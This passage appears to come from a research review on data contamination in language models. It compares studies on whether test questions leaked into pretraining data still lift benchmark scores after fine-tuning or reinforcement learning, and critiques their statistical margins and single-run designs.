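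Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. In the contaminated runs, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP. At the end of this training, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. After fine-tuning on uncontaminated examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the contaminated models led by up to four points, and by more than two in all but one of the reported comparisons.

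They conclude that the leaked information was still in the models and that later training brought it out. However, they trained only one model per condition, and their intervals cover only the sampling of test questions. For two models with about 50 percent accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, their formula gives a margin of 3.8 points, so a two-point gap could be due to chance. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which makes the margin too wide when both models answer the same questions, but accounting for variation between training runs would widen it. The gaps are in the same direction across models, which is better evidence than any single gap.

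Both findings could be correct, because the studies differed greatly in how many times the models trained on each leaked item and in how much fine-tuning followed. In the 2025 version of their study, Yang and colleagues made 20 passes through the pretraining data, so their models trained on each leaked item 20 times, and then fine-tuned for 50 passes. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies of each leaked item and much less fine-tuning.

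Schaeffer and colleagues provide some evidence that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the dose, meaning the number of copies of the test in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems improved their models' predictions of the test solutions when pretraining included fewer than ten copies, and worsened them when it included more. But it improved predictions on problems with new numbers in 14 of 17 conditions, so the models seem to have become better at such problems in general while forgetting the leaked solutions. This evidence too comes from one pretraining run per condition. An experiment that varied both the dose and the length of fine-tuning, with several pretraining runs for each combination, could show where the effect changes direction.
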